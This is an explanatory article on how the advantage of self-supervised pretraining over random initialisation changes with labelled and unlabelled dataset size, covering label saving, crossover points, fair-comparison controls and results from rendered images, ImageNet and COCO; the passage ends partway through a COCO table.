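# How the advantage of self-supervised pretraining depends on dataset size

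## What is compared when pretraining is measured against no pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining means training a neural network on unlabelled data. A network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the weights until the outputs match labels that people have supplied, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the words spoken in a recording. Labelling takes money and expert time, while raw photographs, recordings and text are plentiful, so researchers often train the network first on a task made from the raw data and then on the labelled data. How much this helps, compared with starting the same network from random weights, depends on how many labelled and unlabelled examples they have.

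Pretraining shapes the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers, or representation, from which a final layer makes its prediction. Most current methods use one of a few kinds of task. In masked prediction, the network learns to predict hidden parts of the input, such as words in a sentence or patches of an image, from the rest. In contrastive learning, it learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, such as a crop and a recoloured version, and dissimilar ones to different images. In self-distillation, one copy of the network learns to predict the representation that another copy gives to a second version of the same input, without comparing different inputs. Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) note in *Lifelong Representations* that self-distillation needs some asymmetry between the two copies, because otherwise both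 could learn to give every input the same output.

Labels are commonly used in one of two ways after pretraining. A frozen probe leaves the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a small classifier, often a linear one, on its outputs. Full fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights. A probe score measures how much usable information the representation already holds, while a fine-tuned score measures how good a starting point the weights are. The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about pretraining. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested models pretrained on EEG, which is electrical activity recorded from the scalp. On a dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease, one of the models, LUNA, did no worse under a frozen probe than a copy with random weights. After full fine-tuning, its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.290 lower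 than the copy's.

### Two data sizes and two baselines

"More data" can mean a larger pretraining set size (the amount of unlabelled data used in pretraining) or a larger labelled set size (the number of labelled examples for the final task). An experiment usually varies one and holds the other fixed.

"No pretraining" can also mean two things. Training from scratch means starting the network from random weights and training all of it on the labelled data. An untrained encoder keeps its random starting weights, and the researcher fits only a small classifier on top. This second baseline can do well because a large random network computes thousands of arbitrary mixtures of its input, and a classifier can often find some that separate the classes. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, point to ROCKET, a strong time series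 classifier whose filters are random by design. The untrained encoder's score shows how much of a frozen probe's score comes from the architecture alone.

The natural comparisons are full fine-tuning against training from scratch, and a probe on a frozen pretrained encoder against a probe on an untrained one. Each comparison can be made while varying either data size, which gives four combinations. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented for one imaginary network.

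| Data that grows | Held fixed | Pretrained v. random weights | At the small end | At the large end | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 million unlabelled | Fine-tuned v. from scratch | 70 v. 50 | 90 v. 90 | How many labels make pretraining unnecessary? |
| Labelled, 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 million unlabelled | Frozen probe v. untrained encoder | 65 v. 45 | 80 v. 55 | Does the representation hold more than the architecture supplies by itself? |
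| Unlabelled, 10,000 to 1 million | 1,000 labels | Fine-tuned v. from scratch | 60 v. 50 | 70 v. 50 | Does more raw data give a better starting point? |
| Unlabelled, 10,000 to 1 million | 1,000 labels | Frozen probe v. untrained encoder | 52 v. 45 | 65 v. 45 | Does more raw data give a better representation? |

With 100,000 labels, pretraining has no advantage over training from scratch but a 25-point advantage over an untrained encoder. Adding only unlabelled data doesn't change the baseline's performance, since a network that skips pretraining never uses that data. Labelled data improves both networks. In this example, the advantage over training from scratch falls from 20 points to zero as labels are added, even though the pretrained network improves from 70 to 90, because the network trained from scratch improves faster.

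### Gain, label saving, crossover and plateau

The pretraining gain is the pretrained network's score minus the score of its counterpart trained from random weights on the same number of labels. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) applies this definition to fine-tuned networks at six labelled set sizes, from 2% to 100% of the training set. The number of extra labels needed to raise accuracy by a point depends on the starting accuracy. Moving from 60% to 62% may take a few hundred, while moving from 92% to 94% may take tens of thousands.

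Label saving puts the difference in labels instead. In the definition of Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, it is

U(n) = n̂/n − 1,

where n is the number of labels the pretrained network had and n̂ the number that training from scratch needs for the same score. Suppose a network reaches 84% with 10,000 labels after pretraining, and the same network from scratch first reaches 84% with 25,000. Then U = 25,000/10,000 − 1 = 1.5, so the random start needs 150% more labels. U is zero when pretraining saves nothing and infinite when no number of labels brings the random start level. In practice the from-scratch experiment often just runs out of labels. If it stops at 100,000, and a pretrained network beats its best score with 50,000, all one can conclude is that U(50,000) is greater than 1. A related quantity is the effective data transferred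 of Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*: the extra target-domain data a from-scratch model would need to reach the pretrained model's loss.

In *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026), which uses satellite radar images, pretrained networks needed between 10% and 25% of the labels on two tasks, and between 25% and 50% on two others, to match the score that randomly initialized networks reached with all the labels. The label saving is therefore between 3 and 9 on the first two tasks and between 1 and 3 on the other two. These ranges are wide because the experiment tried only a few label fractions.

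The crossover point is the labelled set size at which the pretraining gain reaches zero. It is hard to estimate precisely because the gain near it is small. *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026), a study of spreadsheet-like data, reports a gain of 0.0074 in AUROC with 5% of the labels and 0.0055 with 10%. With 20%, the pretrained models score 0.9145, below the 0.9173 of models trained from scratch. A line through these averages crosses zero between 10% and 20%. However, none of the differences is statistically significant, so the results are also consistent with zero gain at all three label fractions.

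A plateau is a range of pretraining set sizes in which more unlabelled data no longer improves performance on the final task. It does not imply a crossover, because a pretrained network can keep a large, steady gain over random initialisation even when another million unlabelled images would not increase that gain.

### Power laws, floors and flat curves

Many learning curves follow a power law with a floor,

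L(D) = A·D^(−a) + E.

L is the loss, a measure of error, and D is the amount of data. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets its steepness. E is the loss that remains however much data one adds. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies L − E by 10^(−a), whatever the starting amount.

On logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line of slope −a. With a floor, L − E is still a straight line, but L itself bends and levels off at E. With A = 10, a = 0.5 and E = 1, the loss is 2 at 100 examples, 1.1 at 10,000 and 1.01 at a million. Ignoring the floor and drawing a straight line through the first two points gives an exponent of about 0.13 instead of 0.5. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice. This error can greatly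 inflate estimates of how much data is needed, because halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/a) times the data, as Zhao and Ren (2026) derive in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. That is 4 times the data at an exponent of 0.5 and roughly 200 times at 0.13.

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts loss or score from the amount of data, the model size or the computation. A rising curve alone is not a scaling law. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their power laws fit loss against data with errors 50 to 100 times smaller than those of exponential curves. Zhao and Ren also recommend leaving some scales out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts the results at those scales.

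The formula also fails on very small datasets. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, divide the learning curve into three regions. In the first, error stays flat because the network has too little data to beat guessing. In the second, error falls as a power law, and in the third it levels off at its minimum. In their image experiments, the first region lasted until about 25 labelled images per class. A near-zero gain from pretraining on the smallest datasets may therefore mean only that neither network has learned anything yet.

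At larger dataset sizes, a flat score is harder to interpret. It may be a data plateau, where more of the same data no longer helps, or the model may be too small. Hestness and colleagues trained speech recognisers of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters (weights) stopped improving at about 170 hours and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend up to much larger amounts. Someone who had trained only the smallest model would have wrongly concluded that more audio stops helping after about 170 hours.

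Two networks may also score about the same because the test is near its ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) discusses this as benchmark saturation, in which models improve until a fixed test leaves little room for higher scores. Saturation led researchers to replace the language benchmark GLUE with the harder SuperGLUE. Mistakes in the test labels lower the ceiling further. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network scores about 95%. Two networks that both score 95% on such a test may be far apart on a harder one.

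Changing one thing at a time distinguishes these explanations. Training a larger network on the same data shows whether the limit was network size, and using a harder test shows whether it was the test's ceiling. If neither change helps, the likely explanation is a data plateau.

### The controls a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same architecture for both models, gives the randomly initialized model a longer training schedule and its own learning rate, repeats everything with several random seeds, and keeps the test data out of pretraining. Each of these choices has changed results that were published or could have been.

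Some comparisons use the same architecture with and without pretraining. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) trained the image network EfficientNet-B5 to classify cells, starting from either random or pretrained weights and using the same data splits and optimiser. The network reached 87.99% from random weights and 91.35% from pretrained ones, a gain of 3.4 points. The much smaller EfficientNet-B0 reached 90.00% when pretrained, so comparing it with the randomly initialised B5 would give a gain of only 2 points. For frozen encoders, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim use each model's official code to make five randomly initialised copies, then apply the same preprocessing and classifiers as for the pretrained model, so that only the weights differ.

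The code can also introduce a mismatch. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) re-examined a claim that a little extra self-supervised training on the target recordings improved seizure detection by 36.2 points over a frozen probe. The released code probed the pretrained weights but, by default, started the extra training from random ones. When both sides started from pretrained weights and used the same probe, the gain was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +2.6. Random weights happened to work well on the two patients in the test set, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers rotated the test patients.

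The measured gain from pretraining depends on how long the networks train on the final task, because pretrained weights already respond to edges and textures, while a network with random weights still has to learn these. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) measured this effect on object detection. Its pretraining used labels, but the same argument applies to self-supervised pretraining. After 180,000 steps, the randomly initialized network scored 36.8 and the pretrained one 40.3. With a schedule of 540,000 steps, they scored 41.3 and 41.1 respectively, so the whole gain on the short schedule came from the pretrained network's head start.

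The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Small steps preserve what the model learned in pretraining but leave a randomly initialised model undertrained, which inflates the measured gain from pretraining. Jeon and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for the random start. Separate rates could also favour one side, so they reran the comparison that LUNA had lost by a large margin, using three shared rates, and LUNA still lost by 0.124 to 0.287. It is safest to tune each side's rate separately on validation data, which is kept apart from both the training and test data.

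A comparison of pretrained and untrained models needs several seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and sometimes the data split. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, the pretrained model LaBraM did worse than the same model with random weights by 0.060 on one seed, but better by 0.059 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Untrained encoders also vary. Two random draws of the same encoder's weights differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case, which is larger than many reported gains.

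A fair comparison requires that the pretraining data not overlap with the test data. A network pretrained on the test inputs, even without their labels, has an advantage that will not carry over to new data. Overlap is hard to avoid when researchers draw on the same public archives. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through 22 forecasting models and found that only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. They distinguish direct overlap, where the test series itself was in the training data, from indirect overlap, where a closely related series from the same period was. For example, a model trained on one country's share prices through the 2020 crash has learned something about how other countries' prices moved during it. They cite cases in which overlap improved test scores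 by more than 50%.

The effect is not always that large. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared two groups of rain gauges from the same network, one whose records were in the training files of Chronos, a forecasting model, and one whose records were not. After they corrected for how hard each gauge was to forecast, any advantage from being in the files came to less than 6% of the loss. This result covers one model family and one kind of measurement, and the gauges outside the files had recorded much of the same weather. Repetition seems to matter. When they planted exact copies of test windows in the training data of six models, five needed between 8 and 80 exposures to fit those windows measurably better, and the sixth showed no effect after 320.

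## Synthetic images with an unlimited supply of labels

Finding the labelled set size at which pretraining stops helping means adding labels until the learning curves with and without pretraining meet, and many real datasets have too few labels for that. Newell and Deng avoided this problem by rendering their images with 3D graphics software. When the software renders a chair, the object's class, its orientation and each pixel's distance from the camera are already known, so every image comes with labels for several tasks, including some, such as depth, that are very hard to annotate by hand. Rendering also let them control how hard the images were, which matters because a harder dataset needs more labels before accuracy levels off.

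They wanted long label curves to reflect how networks are trained in practice. Much of the earlier work had tested self-supervised methods with very few labels or with a frozen encoder, but a company that builds pedestrian detection for cars collects as many labels as it can and trains the whole network on them.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose that training from scratch levels off at 95% accuracy with 100,000 labels. Newell and Deng distinguish three things that a pretrained network might do:

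- (a) It levels off higher, say at 97%, and no number of labels closes the gap.
- (b) It levels off at the same 95% but gets there with fewer labels, say 40,000.
- (c) It leads at 1,000 labels, but the two curves merge at, say, 90% and climb the rest of the way together.

The label saving U becomes infinite in (a). In (b), it is still positive when the pretrained network reaches the ceiling, and in (c), it has fallen to zero by then. In (c), pretraining therefore doesn't help anyone with enough labels to get near the ceiling.

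Newell and Deng argue that pretraining could help however many labels there are. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, is not guaranteed to find the best weights, so a better starting point could lead to a better end point. The opposing argument is that pretraining must eventually become useless, because a large enough labelled set covers nearly every kind of input and the network only has to fit it. This assumes that training can fit a large labelled set arbitrarily well. Only an experiment can show which outcome occurs.

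### The rendered datasets

The objects came from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. Newell and Deng used ten classes (airplane, bench, cabinet, car, chair, lamp, sofa, table, watercraft and motorcycle) and rendered the objects floating in empty space. They could switch four sources of variation between an easy and a hard setting.

| Source of variation | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
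| Texture | Flat colours | Patterns and photographed textures on object and background |
| Colour | Each class has its own typical hue | Random, unrelated to class |
| Viewpoint | One fixed view that shows the object clearly | Random rotations, some of them extreme |
| Lighting | Light in a fixed place | Light in a random place |

Combinations of these settings gave 15 datasets. Most had 240,000 images, and the single-object datasets with changing viewpoints had 480,000. Newell and Deng kept 15% of the images for validation and testing and used different 3D models for training and testing, so the network had never seen the chairs it was tested on.

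Two of the four tasks used 64 by 64 pixel images of a single object, and the network predicted either the object's class or which of five directions its top faced. The other two used 128 by 128 pixel images of several objects, and the network predicted either the class or the depth at each point of a 16 by 16 grid.

The four pretraining methods were:

- VAE (variational autoencoder), which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them.
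- Rotation, in which the network guesses whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- CMC (Contrastive Multiview Coding), a contrastive method in which the two versions of an image are its brightness and its colour.
- AMDIM (Augmented Multiscale Deep InfoMax), a contrastive method that uses two altered copies of an image and also compares representations from the middle layers.

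Newell and Deng applied these methods to two image networks, the small ResNet9 and the larger ResNet50. They pretrained on all the training images of a dataset and then fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels. The pretrained networks trained on the labelled data for as long as the networks that started from random weights. If this favours either side, it favours pretraining, so it can't explain a gain that disappears. The comparison for CMC was slightly uneven, because CMC splits the network in two, which leaves about half the weights, and they compared it with the full network trained from scratch. When they also trained the halved network from scratch, the difference was modest.

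### The gain disappeared before accuracy levelled off

Outcome (c) was the most common. On every task, pretraining saved a large share of the labels when there were few, and the saving shrank towards zero as labels were added. The pretrained network lost its advantage while the network trained from scratch was still improving. Newell and Deng plot the savings but do not tabulate them.

The best method depended on the task. On the hardest dataset, CMC was best at classifying objects and estimating their pose, rotation was best at segmentation (classifying each pixel), and AMDIM was best at estimating depth. Choosing a method by its object classification results alone would therefore not have given the best depth estimates.

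Label savings were always higher with ResNet50 than with ResNet9, for two reasons. With few labels, ResNet50 did better than ResNet9 after pretraining but worse when trained from scratch, where it overtook ResNet9 only once there were enough labels. Part of its larger gain therefore comes from a weaker baseline. *Unlocking Telemetry Potential* (2024), a study of heart recordings, describes the same two effects as model size increased.

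Newell and Deng conclude that pretraining helps more on harder images, but their comparisons of one factor at a time gave mixed results. Random colours or textures increased the label saving of CMC, while changing viewpoints reduced it. For AMDIM, textures reduced the saving and viewpoints increased it. For the VAE, each added factor tended to reduce it. Newell and Deng suggest that the VAE has to store every detail it needs to redraw the image, including details irrelevant to the object's class, and that AMDIM's focus on small patches makes it vulnerable to random textures. Harder images seem to increase the gain from pretraining only when the pretraining task teaches the network to ignore the kind of variation that makes them hard.

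Newell and Deng pretrained CMC on 50,000 images instead of 400,000, and in another run halved the training time. Each change either had no effect on later classification or made it modestly worse. So for this method and task, the benefit of more unlabelled images levelled off at or below 50,000.

They infer from the vanishing gain that pretraining works mainly as regularisation, meaning that it keeps the network from memorising a small labelled set. If it helped optimisation, meaning how well the network fits the training data, the gain should persist with many labels. The inference is reasonable for ResNets, whose shortcut connections already make them easy to train, but it may not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind most current large models. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found that a short round of pretraining raised transformers'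 accuracy on the training data, which is an optimisation benefit. In the same experiments, freezing the attention weights (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions) at random values barely changed from-scratch results on all but one dataset, so ordinary supervised training had evidently gained little from adjusting them.

### Why frozen probes picked the wrong method

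Newell and Deng also trained a linear classifier on each frozen ResNet9, using all the labels. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on two datasets, one with every factor on its easy setting and one with every factor on its hard setting. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | All factors easy | All factors hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training of the whole network | 98.5 | 91.5 |
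| AMDIM, frozen | 96.9 | 74.5 |
| CMC, frozen | 88.7 | 69.0 |
| Rotation, frozen | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| VAE, frozen | 71.7 | 31.5 |

AMDIM had the best probe score on seven of the eight datasets tested. After fine-tuning, however, it consistently saved fewer labels than CMC, and fewer than rotation, whose probe scores never reached 40%.

A linear probe can use only the information that the last layer presents in a simple form. A network that has learned to detect rotations may have good early layers, which respond to edges and parts, but last layers that have discarded the object's class. This lowers its probe score, whereas fine-tuning rewrites the last layers and keeps the rest. Newell and Deng's experiment with partial freezing fits this account. They froze one, two or all three of the ResNet9's main blocks and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy fell as they froze more blocks, and it fell least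 for the methods with high probe scores. Freezing some layers helped slightly with 100 to 250 labels, but the best accuracy always came from fine-tuning the whole network. The network recommended for AMDIM had a much better probe score than a ResNet50 of similar size, but lower accuracy after fine-tuning.

Later evidence supports linear probes more. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested how well each kind of score predicted the ranking on other datasets. Linear probes were the best predictor on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means identical rankings). But that average includes predictions of probe scores on the other datasets. Fine-tuning on a small fraction of the ImageNet labels was a better predictor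 of the ranking after fine-tuning, which is what Newell and Deng were interested in.

### Whether the finding held in later experiments

The 2020 study has several limitations. It used small networks, tiny images and methods that predate the common use of masked prediction for images. The renderer can produce endless pictures but only from a limited stock of 3D models, so extra labels mostly add new views of the same objects. The pretraining images also came from exactly the same distribution as the labelled ones, which is rare in practice. In a side experiment with AMDIM and 250 to 4,000 labels, accuracy dropped most consistently when the pretraining images had a fixed viewpoint and the labelled images did not.

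Particle physicists can also simulate labelled data in bulk. *Masked Particle Modeling on Sets* (Golling, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024) pretrained a transformer with 40 million weights to predict masked particles in 100 million simulated jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. The labelled task was to tell ten types of jet apart. With fewer than 10,000 labels, the pretrained network was far ahead of one trained from scratch. With more labels, the network trained from scratch caught up with the fine-tuned one and overtook the frozen probe. The same happened when the final task used four types of jet that had been absent from pretraining. Outcome (a) therefore did not occur here either, with a much larger network and a newer method.

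It did seem to occur when the labelled jets came from a second dataset with a different simulated detector, where the fine-tuned network stayed ahead at every labelled set size. Part of the reason may be that Golling and colleagues measured accuracy in the first experiments but background rejection in this one. Background rejection is one divided by the share of unwanted jets that the classifier lets through, and it can reveal gaps too small to see in accuracy. For example, cutting that share from 1% to 0.8% raises rejection from 100 to 125, but raises accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points if half the jets are unwanted. *Large-Scale Pretraining and Finetuning for Efficient Jet Classification in Particle Physics* (2024) also reports higher rejection at every labelled set size after pretraining on one jet dataset and fine-tuning on another.

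The plateau with more unlabelled data has held up less well. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues, 2026) varied the pretraining set from 100,000 to 100 million jets for a network of about 100,000 weights. After masked-particle pretraining, rejection kept rising with the number of unlabelled jets, and it rose about twice as fast with 1.2 million labels as with 10,000. They tuned the learning rate of the from-scratch network separately and ran three seeds. Pretraining the network to generate jets from noise never gave better classification than training from scratch.

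In Newell and Deng's design, the pretrained network's extra unlabelled data shrinks as the labelled set grows towards the full pretraining set, which might be why the gain disappears. Li, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models*, removed this extra data by pretraining and fine-tuning on the same images. With 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the contrastive method SimCLR still raised accuracy from 42.4% to 54.3%, so the gain on small datasets does not require extra images. With all of CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 91.2%, below the 93.1% of training from scratch.

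On photographs of the retina, however, SimCLR's gain in AUROC was 0.025 with 1% of the data, 0.134 with 10% and still 0.112 with all 35,126 training images. Signs of disease in these photographs can be a few pixels wide, whereas Newell and Deng's objects are large and easy to find. But a difficult task doesn't guarantee a lasting gain, since one method, DINO, gained nothing with the full set. The experiment also doesn't show whether the other gains would disappear with, say, a million retinal photographs.

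Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025) report enough scores in *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* to calculate label savings. They trained a transformer with 4.8 million weights to outline pets in photographs, either from scratch or after it had learned to fill in hidden patches of 200,000 ImageNet images. The score is mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 as a perfect match. The savings in the last column are calculated by linear interpolation between neighbouring from-scratch scores.

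| Labelled images | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain | Label saving U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43.73 | 57.14 | 13.41 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 47.41 | 59.47 | 12.06 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 53.28 | 62.37 | 9.09 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 56.87 | 64.74 | 7.87 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 62.99 | 67.62 | 4.63 | more than 0.5 |
| 6,000 | 65.07 | 68.76 | 3.69 | more than 0 |

The saving falls steadily, as it did on the rendered images, but the labels run out before the curves meet. Bridge and colleagues also list only one fine-tuning schedule, of 100 epochs (passes through the data). With a longer one, the network trained from scratch might have narrowed the gap further.

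## ImageNet classification and COCO object detection

On real photographs, the gain from pretraining at first shrank to nothing as researchers added labels, as it had on Newell and Deng's rendered images. It reappeared when they moved to larger networks and to masked prediction. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and COCO, which has about 118,000. COCO's annotators drew a box around each object from 80 categories, and each image has about seven such objects on average. The COCO score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, names them correctly and draws boxes that closely match the annotators'.

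Typical detectors in the 2018 experiments reached an AP of about 41, and the best systems of 2025 reached 66, so scores from before 2025 are out of date. But the differences between pretraining and random initialization in the older experiments still show what moves the crossover point.

### Selfie on ImageNet, 2019

In *Selfie*, Trinh, Luong and Le (2019) hid patches of each image and trained a network to choose which of several patches from the same image belonged in a given gap. They pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on the whole ImageNet training set without labels. They fine-tuned the full network on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 100% of the labels, tuning the settings each time and running five seeds. They tabulated accuracy, in per cent, for every share except 2%.

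| Share of labels | Approximate number | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64,000 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 128,000 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 256,000 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.28 million | 76.9 | 77.0 | 0.1 |

The gain of 0.1 with all the labels is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.2 for the network trained from scratch. Trinh and colleagues reached it only after tuning the pretraining further. The gain of 1.4 with 20% of the labels is much larger than the variation between seeds. The crossover for this network and method therefore lies between 256,000 and 1.28 million labels.

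Measured in labels, the advantage of pretraining was modest. Based on interpolation between the from-scratch scores, a network trained from scratch needs roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as many labels to match the pretrained network at each label fraction (5%, 10% and 20%). The 11-point gain at 5% looks large because doubling the labels there adds 24 points even without pretraining.

The gain also shrank on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, from 5.2 points with 5% of the labels to 0.7 points with all of them. CIFAR-10 was an exception, since both networks scored 75.9% with 5% of the labels and the largest gain, 1.0 point, came with 8%.

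Trinh and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps most when there are at least ten times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones. Their experiment can't separate the effect of that ratio from the effect of the number of labels, because the unlabelled set was always the same size. They also found that pretrained networks usually ended with a higher training loss but did better on the test images, which is evidence that pretraining acts as a regulariser.

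### COCO with fewer and fewer images

Kaiming He and colleagues showed in 2018 that a long enough training schedule erases the gain from pretraining in object detection on all of COCO. They also repeated the comparison on subsets of COCO and gave a more precise estimate than the Selfie experiments of the dataset size at which the gain disappears, although their pretraining was supervised.

| COCO training images | AP from scratch | AP pretrained | Gain |
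|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 6.4 |

On the subsets, He and colleagues chose training settings that suited the pretrained network and reused them for the randomly initialized one, which favours pretraining. The randomly initialized network still kept up with as few as 10,000 images, although it needed 220,000 training steps there and the pretrained network only 60,000. They estimate that it starts to fall behind somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, they also tuned the settings for the randomly initialized network, which raised its score to 5.4, but it remained far behind. It fitted the training images as well as the pretrained network did, so its problem was overfitting.

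The number of objects may be a better measure of dataset size than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, pretraining kept a clear lead (82.7 to 77.6 on that dataset's own scale) despite 15,000 training images. But a VOC image contains only 2.3 objects on average, so the whole set has about 35,000 objects. That is between the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. This count is consistent with what He and colleagues suspect, that the small number of objects and categories explains the result.

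Pretraining on class labels also taught the network little about exact position. When the score counted only boxes that overlapped closely with the annotators' boxes, the randomly initialized network scored about one point higher than the pretrained one. At locating human joints, the two networks scored about the same (65.6 and 65.5) without any extra training.

### Self-supervised pretraining on COCO, 2020

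In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a contrastive self-supervised method, and trained it on all of COCO until it stopped improving. They used strong augmentation, altering each training image with random flips, crops, large changes of scale and other distortions. The pretrained model reached an AP of 40.4, compared with 41.1 from random initialization. Pretraining with ImageNet labels lowered AP by the same 0.7 points.

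They ran SimCLR only on the full dataset, so its crossover point is unknown. For supervised pretraining, they varied the number of COCO images and used a larger network, EfficientNet-B7. They compared starting from an ordinary ImageNet checkpoint with starting from a better one, which had also been trained on 300 million extra images without human labels.

| COCO training images | AP from scratch | Ordinary ImageNet start | Better ImageNet start |
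|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 (20%) | 30.7 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 59,000 (50%) | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| 118,000 (100%) | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

The gain from the ordinary pretrained weights drops below zero between 24,000 and 59,000 labelled images, and the gain from the better weights between 59,000 and 118,000. Better pretraining moved the crossover to a larger labelled set but did not remove it. Both crossovers occur at larger dataset sizes than in the 2018 experiments, but the network, the detector and the augmentation had all changed, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

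Zoph and colleagues also tried self-training, in which a detector trained on COCO draws boxes on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and a new detector learns from both sets. This raised the ResNet-50's score from 41.1 to 41.9, so the pictures were useful for COCO, although pretraining on them with SimCLR had lowered the score. They suggest that features suited to ImageNet may discard information about position, which a detector needs.

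Pretraining was still needed on small datasets. On PASCAL's segmentation task, which has 1,500 labelled images, models scored 41.5 mIoU without good pretrained weights and 85.2 or more with them.

### Large vision transformers keep a gain

The networks in all these experiments were convolutional, so they process neighbouring pixels together by design. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and learns from data how the patches relate. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) pretrained ViTs by hiding a random 75% of the patches. The ViT, acting as an encoder, processed only the visible patches, and a small decoder network filled in the missing pixels. They then discarded the decoder and fine-tuned the encoder on all the ImageNet labels. Pretraining used the same 1.28 million images as fine-tuning, and no others.

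Earlier recipes for training the baseline from scratch often failed on the larger networks, with the loss becoming undefined. He and colleagues used a new recipe with heavy augmentation, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a running average of the weights over training. The averaging alone raised the largest network's accuracy from 80.9% to 83.1%. They trained from scratch for 200 to 300 epochs but fine-tuned for only 50 to 100. The table also gives their figures for MoCo v3, a contrastive method.

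| Network | Weights | From scratch | MoCo v3 | Masked autoencoder | Gain of masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 82.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 1.3 |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 82.6 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 3.3 |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 83.1 | not given | 86.9 | 3.8 |

Selfie had gained 0.1 points with the same number of labels and a network of about 25 million weights. Increasing the number of weights sevenfold improved accuracy by 0.8 points when training from scratch and by 3.3 points after masked pretraining. If training from scratch catches up with pretraining for these networks, it does so only with more than ImageNet's 1.28 million labels.

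A longer schedule probably would not have closed the gap here, as it did on COCO in 2018. Without the averaged weights, ViT-L and ViT-H were already overfitting, so more passes over the same images would have been unlikely to help.

The gain was much larger on harder pictures. On ImageNet-Adversarial, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, ViT-H scored 68.2% after pretraining and 33.1% from scratch, with no further training on such pictures. But the smallest network, ViT-B, did slightly better from scratch on three of the four altered versions of ImageNet that He and colleagues tried.

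Masked pretraining also produced a gain on COCO. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compared five initializations on all 118,000 images. The study tuned each by the same procedure, training the randomly initialized model for up to 400 epochs and the others for up to 100.

| Starting point | AP with ViT-B | AP with ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
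| Random weights | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Supervised, ImageNet labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 47.9 | 49.3 |
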